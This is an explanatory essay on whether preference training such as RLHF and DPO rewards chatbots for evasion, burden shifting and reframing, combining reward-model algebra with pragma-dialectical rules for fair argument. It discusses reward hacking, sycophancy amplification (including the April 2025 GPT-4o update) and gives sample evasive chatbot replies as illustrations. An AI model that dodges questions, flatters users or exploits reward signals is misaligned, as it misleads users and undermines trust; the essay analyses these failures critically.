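# Does training AI on human preferences reward unfair argument?

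## Why might training on human preferences reward unfair argument?

In preference training, a stage of building a language model, developers train the model to give replies that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on preference training because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as clarity or tact, cannot be checked against an answer key. But people can prefer a reply for reasons that have little to do with whether it addresses the point at issue. A model trained on their choices might therefore learn to win arguments by avoiding the question, shifting the burden of proof to the other party, or quietly changing the subject.

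Suppose a chatbot recommends a reading scheme to a teacher, saying that pupils in a trial made good progress over a year, and the teacher asks whether the trial had a comparison group. The chatbot could smoothly avoid the question by thanking the teacher for caring about evidence, describing how the pupils grew in confidence and how warmly their schools spoke of the scheme, and ending on the importance of giving every child a love of books. Or it could answer plainly, "No. It tested the same pupils before and after, so I can't say how much of the gain came from the scheme." A rater who checks each reply against the question will choose the plain answer, but one who is skimming, with two hundred pairs still to compare, may well choose the smooth one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the rater's own state while labelling as a separate source of bias, which later training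 can absorb and amplify.

### From paired replies to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers begin with a model that has already learned to respond to instructions by imitating good examples. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that comparisons are popular because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Some rating forms allow a tie. Others, including the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude, require raters to lean one way even when they can hardly tell two replies apart. Most developers then keep only which reply was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

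From these choices they fit a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Equal scores mean each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It also reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste to one number, so the reward model has no separate score for whether a reply answered the question. If raters choose smooth replies,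 the reward model learns to score highly whatever those replies have in common.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, to write replies that score well. Developers usually have it maximise

average score − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point. To measure it, they take the policy's own replies and average the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes each one than the starting model did. The weight β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

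Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy to make preferred replies more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they were under the starting model. In theory it has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so a bias in the raters' choices still reaches the policy, but more directly. With AI feedback, an AI judge (a language model following written instructions) makes the choices instead of a person, so the judge's bias matters instead of the raters'.

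Few leading models now learn from preferences alone. In mathematics and programming, a checker can test the answer. Policy-gradient training can use the result as a reward, but DPO can't because it learns only from preference data, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a Chinese open-weight model with rule-based checks and test cases wherever these worked. For everything else, the policy itself replaced the conventional reward model and judged replies against written rubrics, with a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026), on another Chinese model, describes combining fixed rules, learned reward models and language models acting as judges. It warns that learned reward models are the most open to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits superficial patterns instead of improving.

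How developers combine the signals affects how much room there is for evasion. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that a single reward model could score both mathematics and chat prompts, keeping the gains in mathematics and adding most of those in open-ended chat. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks replies by checkable correctness first and uses a learned preference only to order the rest, so a correct proof ranks above a charming but wrong one. This helps the teacher less, because the smooth reply need not contain an error that a checker could find, and the ranking then depends on preference. A rubric could include whether the reply answers the question, but a judge would have to apply it well.

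### Three links that can fail separately

For preference training to make models argue unfairly in this way, raters must prefer unfair moves, reward models must learn or exaggerate that preference, and training must make the policy use such moves more often. An unfair move here means a contribution that breaks a rule for settling a disagreement on its merits. Evidence that one of these three conditions holds does not show that the others do.

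Raters may dislike evasion whenever they notice it, in which case how often they penalise it depends on how often they notice. They may also choose evasive replies for some other quality, such as warmth or polish. To separate the two, a researcher needs a minimal pair, meaning two replies that are alike except that one dodges the question. If raters still choose the dodge, they are rewarding evasion itself. If they don't, training may spread evasion anyway, because it reinforces evasive replies if they score higher on average, whatever the reason. A developer would need to know which of these was happening to fix the problem.

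Reward models can fail to learn a weak preference from noisy data. They can also overgeneralize it, rewarding smoothness on prompts where the raters would have insisted on an answer. Where an AI judge has replaced the raters, a study of human judgement provides little evidence about the scores that the policy is trained to maximize.

Even a biased reward model may barely change the policy, because the policy may hardly ever produce evasive replies for the reward to favour, or because another reward may hold them down. The balance between rewards can also shift. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to the company, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the merits) in check. A model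 could also become more evasive after training for reasons unrelated to raters' taste, for example because its developer taught it to avoid certain topics. Finding more evasion after training than before is therefore not enough to show that the reward caused it.

### How a slight preference can grow

Suppose that raters, comparing an evasive reply with a straight one, choose the evasive reply 55% of the time. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round gives the gap in score between them:

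ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

For the objective above, Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible policy in closed form. It takes each reply's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(score / β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. When two kinds of reply are compared, the rescaling cancels, and what remains is a rule about odds:

new odds of evasion = old odds × exp(gap / β)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2.0), or about 7.4. A model that evades 20% of the time before training has odds of 0.25 (one evasive reply to four straight ones). Training raises the odds to about 1.86, or a rate of 65%. The trained model is more evasive than the raters' choices would suggest. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that this kind of training does not simply reproduce the raters' split, because the result also depends on how the starting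 model behaves.

The same rule gives very different results as the inputs change. Each figure below is the final evasion rate for a model that starts at 20%.

| Raters choose the evasive reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 51% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% | over 99% |

In the top row, raters lean towards the straight answer by the same small margin, and training almost eliminates evasion. Training exaggerates whichever way the raters lean, so the argument depends on their actual preferences, which the algebra cannot establish. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed setting for the penalty weight β in one open training library, so the right-hand column is plausible. But the weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

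The calculation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' 55% preference exactly, and that every evasive reply scores exactly 0.20 higher than every straight one, or at least that whatever else affects the scores is distributed the same way across both kinds. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that no other reward affects the result.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when the gap is uneven. Its theorem covers any behaviour that one can flag in a reply, including evasion as well as sycophancy. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's replies, it is associated with higher values of exp(score / β). Winning a majority of rater votes does not guarantee this. For example, an evasive reply might beat nine out of ten straight replies 60% of the time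 but lose to the tenth, an unusually good one, 99% of the time. The evasive reply wins 54% of all the comparisons, yet its score is about 0.09 below the straight replies' average, and training would make evasion rarer. Conversely, a few evasive replies with extremely high scores can make evasion more common when the penalty is weak.

The result also depends on how often the model evades before training. At β = 0.1 and a 55% preference, a model that starts out evading 1% of the time ends at about 7%, while one that never evades stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, where a model already confident of the right answer shifts very little.

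They also tested the mechanism on questions where the user had voiced a false belief. For each one, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies with public reward models, and the agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the rest. This is good evidence that the sign of the score gap predicts whether agreement becomes more or less likely. It is weaker evidence for the size of the jump in the worked example, because picking the best of several samples differs from training, and the test concerned agreement, which may be easier for a reward model to detect than a missing answer.

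Real training runs also stop short of the optimum and use reward models fitted to limited data. Some set the penalty differently. Lambert recounts that the first application of RLHF to language models used a target for drift, with a controller that raised β whenever the policy overshot it, so large changes in other qualities would also have restrained evasion more strongly. A KL penalty remains the most popular restraint in RLHF, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but recipes for training agents that use tools, including GLM-5's, increasingly omit it. Without the penalty, the formula can no longer be used to predict where training will end. That would be worrying with a biased reward model, because the only remaining optimum is whatever scores highest. But those recipes rely heavily on checkable rewards, which Lambert describes as much less prone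 to over-optimisation. Even without a penalty, a policy that learns from its own samples also tends to stay fairly close to where it began.

### Falsehood and deceit are separate matters

A fact-checker might find nothing to correct in the smooth reply to the teacher. The pupils may have grown in confidence, the schools may have praised the scheme, and a love of books is a good thing. But the reply doesn't tell the teacher whether there was a comparison group, which was the question. A chatbot that wrongly says "Yes, it had a comparison group" has at least answered the question and made a claim that the teacher can check. Tests of factual accuracy can therefore miss unfair argument, and making a chatbot more accurate need not make it fairer.

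The claim also doesn't require a model to intend anything. The calculation has no term for the policy's aims or for what it thinks the teacher believes. Training raises the probability of replies that score well, and a model could learn evasion this way, much as it learns to favor bulleted lists. Some models may also deceive on purpose, but showing this requires separate evidence, such as signs that the model had the answer and withheld it in order to mislead. A model that deceives on purpose might not evade questions at all, since it could answer each one directly with invented figures.

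## By what rules is a move in an argument unfair?

A reply can be unfair without being false or deceitful, so judging fairness requires a separate standard. Logic textbooks traditionally use a list of fallacies, which they define as arguments that seem valid but aren't. Examples include the straw man (attacking a position the other person never took) and the ad hominem (attacking the person instead of the claim).

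The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin complained in *Fallacies* (1970) that textbook writers in this tradition had repeated the same names and examples for generations without a theory of what the items had in common. Some items on the list did not fit the definition. Begging the question, where the conclusion is already among the premises, is valid, because any claim follows from itself. "Have you stopped cheating at cards?" is unfair to someone who never cheated, but it is a question, not an argument. Hamblin also objected to the word "seems", which makes a fallacy depend on who is listening.

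Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, at the University of Amsterdam, based their theory, pragma-dialectics, on the purpose of arguing. It describes how two people would argue if they wanted to settle a disagreement on its merits, and derives rules from that description. Under these rules, a fallacy is any move that breaks a rule and so makes the disagreement harder to settle that way.

### How a critical discussion runs

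Suppose Ana tells a town meeting that the buses should be free, and Ben doubts it. Ana has put forward a standpoint, which makes her the protagonist, the party who must defend it. Ben is the antagonist, who questions the standpoint and her arguments for it. According to van Eemeren and Garssen's *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, they have resolved their difference only if the discussion leads Ana to give up her standpoint or Ben to give up his doubt. Their duties in the argument depend on what they say in public, not on their motives, so those duties would be the same even if Ana were after votes and Ben owned a taxi firm.

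This ideal exchange, called a critical discussion, has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties identify their disagreement. In the opening stage, they settle who will defend what, by which rules, and which facts both accept. In the argumentation stage, Ana gives her reasons and Ben tests them with critical questions. In the concluding stage, they decide together whether her defence has succeeded.

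Real arguments seldom run in this order, and people often skip the opening stage because they assume they share enough common ground. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer the model as a standard for judging arguments. In *Código de conducta para discutidores razonables* (2010), a Spanish translation of a chapter from their 2004 book, they explain that the aim is to test standpoints as critically as possible rather than to produce as much agreement as possible. If Ben gives in because he wants to go home, Ana has not defended her standpoint. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser, in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (2001), class that outcome, like the death of the protagonist, as an incidental way of getting rid of the burden of proof.

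### The ten rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst put the rules into a short code of conduct, half-jokingly known as the ten commandments. The wording below is simplified, and the example breaches come from Ana and Ben's argument.

| Rule | What it requires | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Let the other party put forward standpoints and doubt yours. | Ana: "You drive everywhere, so you don't get a say." |
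| 2. Burden of proof | Defend your standpoint when asked to. | Ana: "Well, prove that it wouldn't work." |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only a standpoint that the other party has put forward. | Ben: "So you want the state to pay for everything." |
| 4. Relevance | Defend your standpoint with arguments that bear on it. | Ana: "Our drivers are the friendliest in the county." |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Don't invent hidden assumptions for the other party or disown your own. | Ben: "You're assuming that nobody poor owns a car." |
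| 6. Starting point | Don't misstate what the two of you have agreed. | Ana: "As we all accept, traffic is our worst problem." (Ben never accepted it.) |
| 7. Validity | Reasoning offered as logically conclusive must be valid. | Ana: "If free buses work, traffic falls. Traffic fell, so they work." |
| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning must use a suitable type of argument, correctly. | Ana: "It worked in the next town, so it will work here." (She won't discuss whether the towns are alike.) |
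| 9. Closure | Give up a standpoint whose defence failed, and drop a doubt that the other party has answered. | Ben: "You haven't shown that it cuts traffic, so it doesn't." |
| 10. Usage | Speak clearly, and don't deliberately misread the other party. | Ana uses "free" to mean "no fare" in one sentence and "no cost to anyone" in the next. |

The ten rules simplify a more technical procedure of fifteen. *Reasonableness In Context* (2014) distinguishes the short code, which contains only duties and prohibitions, from the long procedure, which also contains definitions. For example, one rule in the long procedure obliges a protagonist to retract a standpoint that the antagonist has conclusively attacked. Another defines a conclusive attack as one in which the antagonist has successfully challenged either the content of the argument or its power to justify the standpoint. Someone who applies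 only the short code has to find such definitions elsewhere. Van Eemeren and Garssen call the rules heuristic and not algorithmic, so two careful judges could disagree about a case.

**Burden of proof.** Ana must defend her claim because she made it. Ben can doubt it, and ask as many hard questions as he likes, without having to prove anything. If he says that the fares should stay, the dispute becomes "mixed", meaning that each side has a standpoint and must defend it. The nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately would have favoured Ben, because he presumed in favour of existing institutions and put the burden on whoever wanted change. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser reply that people often disagree about what the status quo is, and that neither standpoint in a mixed dispute can be taken for granted. For fairness, they would have the side whose standpoint is easier to defend go first.

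Some theorists, including Nicholas Rescher and Douglas Walton, hold that once Ana has given a plausible argument, the burden passes to Ben. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that only the initiative shifts. It is Ben's turn to speak, but Ana must still answer any relevant questions he raises until none remain or she withdraws the claim.

A speaker can openly evade the burden of proof. Van Eemeren's *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009) discusses a Mr Geertsma, whom the Dutch newspaper *Het Parool* quoted in 1981. He made an allegation about where a large sum of money came from, then added that he couldn't prove it and that finding out was not his responsibility. Subtler speakers word a claim so that it seems to need no defence, for example by starting with "It is clear that" or "I assure you that". They can also use what van Eemeren and Houtlosser call hermetic phrasing, as in "The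 Frenchman is essentially intolerant". If someone points to a tolerant Frenchman, the speaker can reply that he only seems tolerant on the surface and is intolerant in essence.

**Standpoint and relevance.** Ben breaks the standpoint rule when he attacks a more extreme claim than Ana's, because refuting that claim doesn't refute hers. If she responds by defending state funding in general, the two will be arguing about something neither set out to discuss. Ana breaks the relevance rule if she defends a related claim, such as that buses are pleasant, or if she offers no argument and relies on feeling or her own good character. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow emotion, so Ana may describe a pensioner stranded in the rain, provided that the story accompanies or conveys a reason for making the buses free.

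To tell whether Ana has misstated the starting point she and Ben agreed on, an observer needs a record of what each has accepted. Hamblin proposed keeping a commitment store for each speaker, a running list of what that speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. In one of Hamblin's dialogue systems, a statement goes into the speaker's store and also into the listener's, unless the listener objects at once. If Ana says "Half the town has no car" and Ben doesn't object, she may build on it. If he says "I don't grant that", the claim stays in her store alone and he can ask her to support it. When Ana says "As we all accept", she is trying to put a claim in Ben's store without giving him the chance to object.

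Pragma-dialecticians adopted the idea. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser distinguish explicit agreements, which neither party may simply take back, from assumptions each party draws from the context, which either may still reject. Because an agreed starting point needs no defence, it is tempting to present a contested claim as already agreed.

**Closure.** A successful defence shows that a standpoint can survive the antagonist's doubts, given what the antagonist has conceded. It does not show that the standpoint is true. A failed defence obliges whoever made the claim to give it up, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Van Eemeren and Garssen illustrate this mistake with someone who concludes that the drug ecstasy is "absolutely harmless" because nobody could prove it harmful. Some institutions do have to act on a failed proof, as when a criminal court must acquit because it cannot establish guilt.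 Van Eemeren and Houtlosser suspect that the move gets its persuasive force from such settings.

**Usage.** Unclear wording can do harm at any stage. Ben might agree that the buses should be "free", meaning without fares, while Ana thinks he has agreed to a scheme that costs taxpayers nothing. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call this a pseudo-resolution. In a pseudo-difference, people who agree keep arguing because they have misunderstood each other.

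### Why successful fallacies resemble fair moves

Ana wants to settle the question, but she also wants to win. Early versions of pragma-dialectics dealt only with the first aim. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser later added an account of how people try to win while staying within the rules, which they call strategic manoeuvring.

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, in *Effectiveness Through Reasonableness* (2012), describe three aspects of strategic manoeuvring. Ana chooses her topic when she opens with commuters and doesn't mention the budget until someone asks. She adapts to her audience when she talks to shopkeepers about customers and to parents about the school run. She chooses her presentation when she gives the cost as a pound a week for each household instead of several million a year. All of this is fair. Her manoeuvring "derails", in the theory's term, when the wish to win leads her to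 break a rule, for instance if Ben asks for the total cost and she goes back to talking about shopkeepers.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser go through the discussion stage by stage, setting out constructive and fallacious ways to handle the burden of proof. Many of them pair up closely:

| Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|
| Limiting the scope of a standpoint when putting it forward | Quietly weakening it after promising to defend more |
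| Saying that one only doubts the other party's claim | Passing off an opposing standpoint as mere doubt |
| Building on what the other party has conceded | Treating a disputed claim as conceded |
| Pressing the questions that the other party finds hardest | Repeating questions that the other party has answered satisfactorily |
| Stressing the parts of one's case that held up | Declaring victory while ignoring gaps that one has admitted |

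Because few people want to look unreasonable, an arguer who is tempted to break a rule tends to stretch an acceptable move instead of using a plainly different one. Listeners also normally assume that a contribution is meant to be reasonable. Fair moves and fallacies are harder to tell apart than cats and dogs, to use van Eemeren and colleagues' comparison, because each kind of move has sound and unsound versions, and the line between them can depend on the setting. A lawyer may cite precedent as an authority in a civil case, but a scientist who did the same in a dispute about data would be making a mistake.

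This brings back the "seems" that Hamblin wanted to remove from the definition, but as something to explain. If listeners mark down the unfairness they recognise, the fallacies that still win arguments should mostly be those that listeners take for fair moves, rather than threats and insults. A hidden breach is also harder to challenge, because anyone who alleges a fallacy must defend that claim, and a speaker who was ambiguous can deny having meant what the accuser says they meant.

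The prediction depends on an assumption about listeners that doesn't follow from the rules, and experiments on whether people share the rules are relevant to that assumption. Van Eemeren and colleagues say their model is a standard for arguments, so no observation of how people behave could refute it. They test separate hypotheses derived from the model. They also conclude that an unreasonable contribution won't persuade, which is hard to reconcile with fallacies that go unnoticed. The two are more compatible if people are persuaded by what appears reasonable, since a well-disguised fallacy still does.

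### Rival accounts of fallacy

Two people can follow all ten rules and agree on something false. The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel, who think the point of argument is to reach justified beliefs, consider this a serious defect. Lumer makes the same objection in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006). Using an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Lumer argues that if the goal were simply to end disagreement, a mediator who found out which party gave way more easily, and pressured that one, would be doing an excellent job. Yet being right sometimes means remaining in disagreement with others, as it did for Galileo. Letting the parties choose their own rules of reasoning doesn't solve the problem. They might agree to commit the gambler's fallacy, or to admit only arguments with an even number of premises, and their agreement would not make the reasoning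 any better.

The demand that argument serve truth is much older than this dispute. ICAR's *Rules*, an encyclopaedia entry from a language-research laboratory in France, reproduces seven "Rules for Honorable Controversy" that Levi Hedge published in 1838. Hedge wrote that the professed aim of controversy is truth, not victory.

The mediator is the weakest part of Lumer's case. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst want standpoints tested, and Lumer grants that they admit no such tricks and require premises, logic and argument. Lumer considers this inconsistent, because it attaches sound standards of reasoning to the wrong goal. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also reply that an account built on truth and plausibility covers only part of what is at stake when people argue about policy and morals. For example, whether free buses would reduce traffic is a factual question, but whether the town ought to pay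 for them depends partly on what its people value.

These replies do not answer the objection about shared error. If Ana and Ben both trust a faulty traffic survey, the rules give neither of them a reason to doubt it. Lumer points out that the 1984 version of the procedure let the parties settle a premise by observing together, and that the 2004 version dropped this option. Following the rules is therefore poor evidence that a conclusion is true. Lumer would make justified consensus the goal, which would bring accuracy back into the standard. But it is more useful to measure accuracy and rule-following separately when testing whether preference training encourages evasion, because a combined score would not show that a model had become both more accurate and more evasive.

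The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in work they published in 2007, attack the traditional list from another direction. They argue that many named fallacies are forms of argument that can be strong or weak, depending on the probabilities. Take the argument from ignorance: "Nobody has found that this drug does harm, so it is safe." Suppose that the drug is as likely to be safe as harmful before testing, that thorough tests would detect harm in 90% of harmful drugs, and that they would raise a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. Bayes' rule then gives

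odds of safety after a clean result = odds before × (0.95 / 0.10) = 9.5

so the drug is now about 90% likely to be safe. If the tests would detect only 10% of harmful drugs, the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability barely moves, from 50% to 51%. The wording is the same in both cases. A judge who marks every argument from ignorance as a fallacy will wrongly condemn the good one.

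Pragma-dialecticians can accept most of this. Their complaint about ecstasy concerned the leap to "absolutely harmless", and van Eemeren and colleagues reserve the traditional fallacy names for the unsound cases. They treat some personal attacks as fair. In one of their examples, a researcher boasts of impeccable scientific integrity, and a critic may answer that the researcher has twice been caught tampering with results. The Bayesian account also fills a gap in the argument scheme rule, which requires people to apply a type of argument "correctly" but gives no measure of how much support the argument then provides.

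Probabilities cannot settle who owes whom an answer. If Ben asks about the cost and Ana changes the subject, he might reasonably infer that the figure is embarrassing, and he could use Bayes' rule to work out how much to adjust his belief. But the rule would not show that Ana had failed in a duty. Evasion and burden shifting are mostly procedural failures like this, so rules about obligations suit them better than a measure of evidence does. A measure of evidence is better for judging the arguments that people do give.

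Douglas Walton doubts that one set of rules can cover every conversation. In his theory, negotiation, joint deliberation and persuasion have different goals, and a move is fair if it suits the goal of the dialogue. A union that says "Raise our pay or we strike" is negotiating normally, but in a discussion of whether the current pay is just, the same threat would not support either answer.

Pragma-dialecticians reply that the rules stay the same but what counts as breaking them varies with context. *Reasonableness In Context* gives the example of Prime Minister's Questions in the British House of Commons, where one member may attack another over something in the other's party manifesto. Elsewhere this could be a straw man, but members of parliament answer for their party's positions as well as their own, so the attack addresses a standpoint the other side has committed itself to.

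Some institutions change the duties themselves. Courts set a deadline for appeals, after which the winner no longer has to defend the verdict. *Reasonableness In Context* classes this limit as legally defensible but unreasonable by the standards of critical discussion, because it exists to provide certainty, not to test the verdict. An altered duty counts as reasonable only if it makes up for a condition of fair discussion that the setting lacks. Walton and the Amsterdam school differ less in practice than they seem to, because both need to know what kind of conversation is going on before they can judge a move. They disagree about rules, like the deadline, that serve the institution well but make for worse argument.

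### When one party is an assistant

In pragma-dialectics, a party's commitments come from what it says. Hamblin held that speaking commits us whether or not we believe our words, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser agree. A chatbot can therefore have commitments even if it has no opinions. If it replies that free buses reduce traffic, it has put forward a standpoint, and a user who doubts that standpoint is entitled to a defence or a retraction.

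The role can change with the request, however. A chatbot asked to make the case for free buses acts as protagonist for a standpoint the user assigned. If it is asked to find holes in the user's case, it is an antagonist and has no burden of proof. If it sets out considerations on both sides, it takes no position on the main question, although the user can still challenge any single claim. A judge who applied the burden of proof rule without looking at the request could easily fault a chatbot for not defending a claim it never made.

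In many exchanges the user is only asking for information, and nobody has disagreed with anything. Pragma-dialecticians already extend their model to texts with a single author. Hitchcock (2003) observes that they analyse such a text as if the author were anticipating a rational critic's responses. One can read a chatbot's advice in the same way, by asking which questions a sensible doubter would raise. But the judge then has to invent the doubts, and it is hard to call a reply evasive for not answering a question that nobody asked.

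The parties are also unequal. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules presuppose certain states of mind and social circumstances, which they call higher-order conditions, and the model assumes that both sides are competent in the subject. A patient usually cannot question a doctor on equal terms. To make up for the patient's lack of expertise, *Reasonableness In Context* endorses a heavier burden for doctors, who should ideally present every available treatment with the evidence for and against it. The same reasoning would support asking a chatbot to volunteer the weaknesses of its advice when the user is unlikely to know what to ask, though the case is weaker when the user is the expert.

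Another condition is that no superior should dictate a party's standpoint and arguments. A chatbot doesn't meet this condition if its developer or operator has told it what position to take. Van Eemeren and Garssen treat an exchange as a critical discussion unless such conditions clearly fail. Taken strictly, that exception would exclude much of what chatbots write. It would also exclude press secretaries, yet reporters can still justifiably complain when a press secretary dodges a question. The rules can identify the dodge even when nobody expects the discussion to change the official position.

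The model of critical discussion fits least well when a chatbot gives way too easily. If a user says "I don't think that's right" and the chatbot withdraws a claim it could have defended, it has not broken the burden of proof rule, because retracting a standpoint ends the duty to defend it. This is sycophancy, and it defeats the purpose of a critical discussion because the two now agree without having tested the claim. But it doesn't require any of the evasion or distortion that the rules were written to catch. A measure of unfair moves could therefore give a perfect score to a chatbot that never defended its claims.

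## When are evasion, burden shifting and reframing unfair in a chatbot's reply?

Suppose a chatbot has told a user that a four-day week raises output, and the user asks what evidence there is for factories. Having made the claim, the chatbot must defend it or take it back. It might give any of these replies:

| Reply | Wording | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "The trials I had in mind were in offices, and I don't know of any good ones in factories. I should have limited my claim to office work." | None |
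| Wellbeing | "Staff on a four-day week feel less stressed and see more of their families, and few of them want to go back." | Relevance |
| Counter-demand | "Can you show that output falls in factories? If not, there's no reason to treat them differently." | Burden of proof |
| "Real question" | "The real question is whether we value people or just see them as units of production." | Standpoint |

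In the narrowing reply, the chatbot gives up its claim about factories and keeps the one about offices. This is a late but open retraction of the part it can't defend. Replying "I was only ever talking about offices" would be unfair, because it would blame the user for thinking the chatbot's general claim included factories.

The other three replies give the user no evidence, so in each one the chatbot fails in its duty to defend the claim. The table names the rule that best describes each failure. The wellbeing reply is irrelevant as a defence because reducing stress is different from increasing output. It would become relevant if the chatbot argued that rested staff make fewer mistakes on the production line, and the user could then ask for evidence about mistakes. The "real question" reply treats a request for evidence as a sign that the user doesn't value people, a position the user never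 took.

### Evasion

Evasion means replying without answering the question or objection and without saying so. Indirect answers and open refusals are fair. A reply counts as an answer, even an indirect one, if someone shown the question and the reply can say what the answer was. "All the trials I know of were in offices" is an answer, because anyone can work out that the chatbot knows of none in factories. A reply is an open refusal if the chatbot says that it isn't answering. "I'd rather not discuss particular industries" is unhelpful, but nobody would mistake it for an answer. The wellbeing reply is evasive because it neither gives an answer nor says that it hasn't.

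*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) tested a similar distinction on 474 students in Arizona. Each student read one short exchange and rated the reply. In one evasive reply, Diane asks Sam whether he is worried about a project that his boss seems to be mishandling, and Sam praises the boss for standing behind his work. In one indirect reply, Chris asks Mary to move in, and Mary says that she is awfully busy with school. The students also chose the best paraphrase of the reply from "yes", "no" and "I am not going to answer you now", worded to fit the exchange. They chose "no" for the indirect answers more often than the overall pattern of choices would predict, but not for the evasions. The association was weak, however, and many students chose "I am not going to answer you now" for each of the three kinds of reply, so many did read the evasions as refusals to answer.

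The students rated evasions as more relevant, responsive and reasonable than open refusals. If people who rate chatbots shared this preference, they would reward evasion over open refusal. But the refusals in the study were curt ("Come on, let's talk about something else"), and a chatbot would normally give a reason. The students also judged one reply each instead of choosing between two, so the result is only indirect evidence about raters' preferences, the first step in the argument about preference training.

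*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* argues that evasion is harmful because it is covert. Questioners can object or ask again if they hear a refusal, but they will move on if they think they have an answer. An open refusal can still be unfair. If the chatbot declined to discuss the evidence for factories but kept its claim about them, it would be openly breaking the burden of proof rule, as Mr Geertsma did in *Het Parool*.

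### Burden shifting

Burden shifting means making the other party disprove a claim that you should be defending. It resembles asking people to support what they have said, which is fair. A reader can tell the two apart by writing out the claim that the chatbot wants proved and looking for it in the user's messages. This user asked about factories and never claimed that output falls there, so the chatbot's demand for proof shifts the burden.

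If the user had said "It would cut output in a factory", the chatbot could fairly ask why, but it would still have to defend its own claim. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), a pragma-dialectical study of the burden of proof, describes arguers who unfairly treat the question of who should argue first as a choice of who has to argue at all. In one of the study's dialogues, Eric wants to raise a speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour and Peter wants to keep it as it is. When asked for his reasons, Peter tells Eric to explain why it should be 150. Peter could reasonably ask Eric to start, since Eric is proposing the change, but Peter would still have to give his own reasons afterwards.

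The study makes an exception for accusations that the accused cannot disprove. Someone whose partner alleges an affair need not prove there wasn't one, but should answer any evidence the partner offers. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser likewise consider it unfair to make people prove that they have no personal interest in their claim. So if the user said, "Prove that nobody paid your developer to promote this", the chatbot would not be shifting the burden of proof by asking what grounds the user had for suspecting a payment.

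Wording that protects a claim from challenge can also be fair. A chatbot might present a claim as self-evident by saying, "It goes without saying that rested people produce more." This is fair if the user already accepts the claim, since an agreed point needs no defence, but unfair if the user has just asked for evidence.

A chatbot might also vouch for a claim personally, as in "You can take it from me that it works in factories." *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* points out that the user must then either accept the claim or openly distrust the speaker. Citing a source that the user can check is fair. A reader can test a reply by deleting the assurance and seeing whether any reason is left. In this example there may be none, because a chatbot has no first-hand experience of factories.

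A chatbot that makes a hermetic claim, such as "a properly run four-day week always raises output", can dismiss any factory where output fell as badly run. It could fairly set a condition in advance, for example by limiting the claim to factories that stagger shifts to keep the line moving. The test is whether some result would make the chatbot give up the claim. The limited claim passes because a factory that staggered its shifts and produced less would refute it.

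### Reframing

Reframing means replacing the issue, or the other person's standpoint, with a different one. A doctor does this fairly when a patient asks which antibiotic to take and the doctor explains that the illness is viral. Reframing is unfair when the speaker hides the change or distorts what the other person said.

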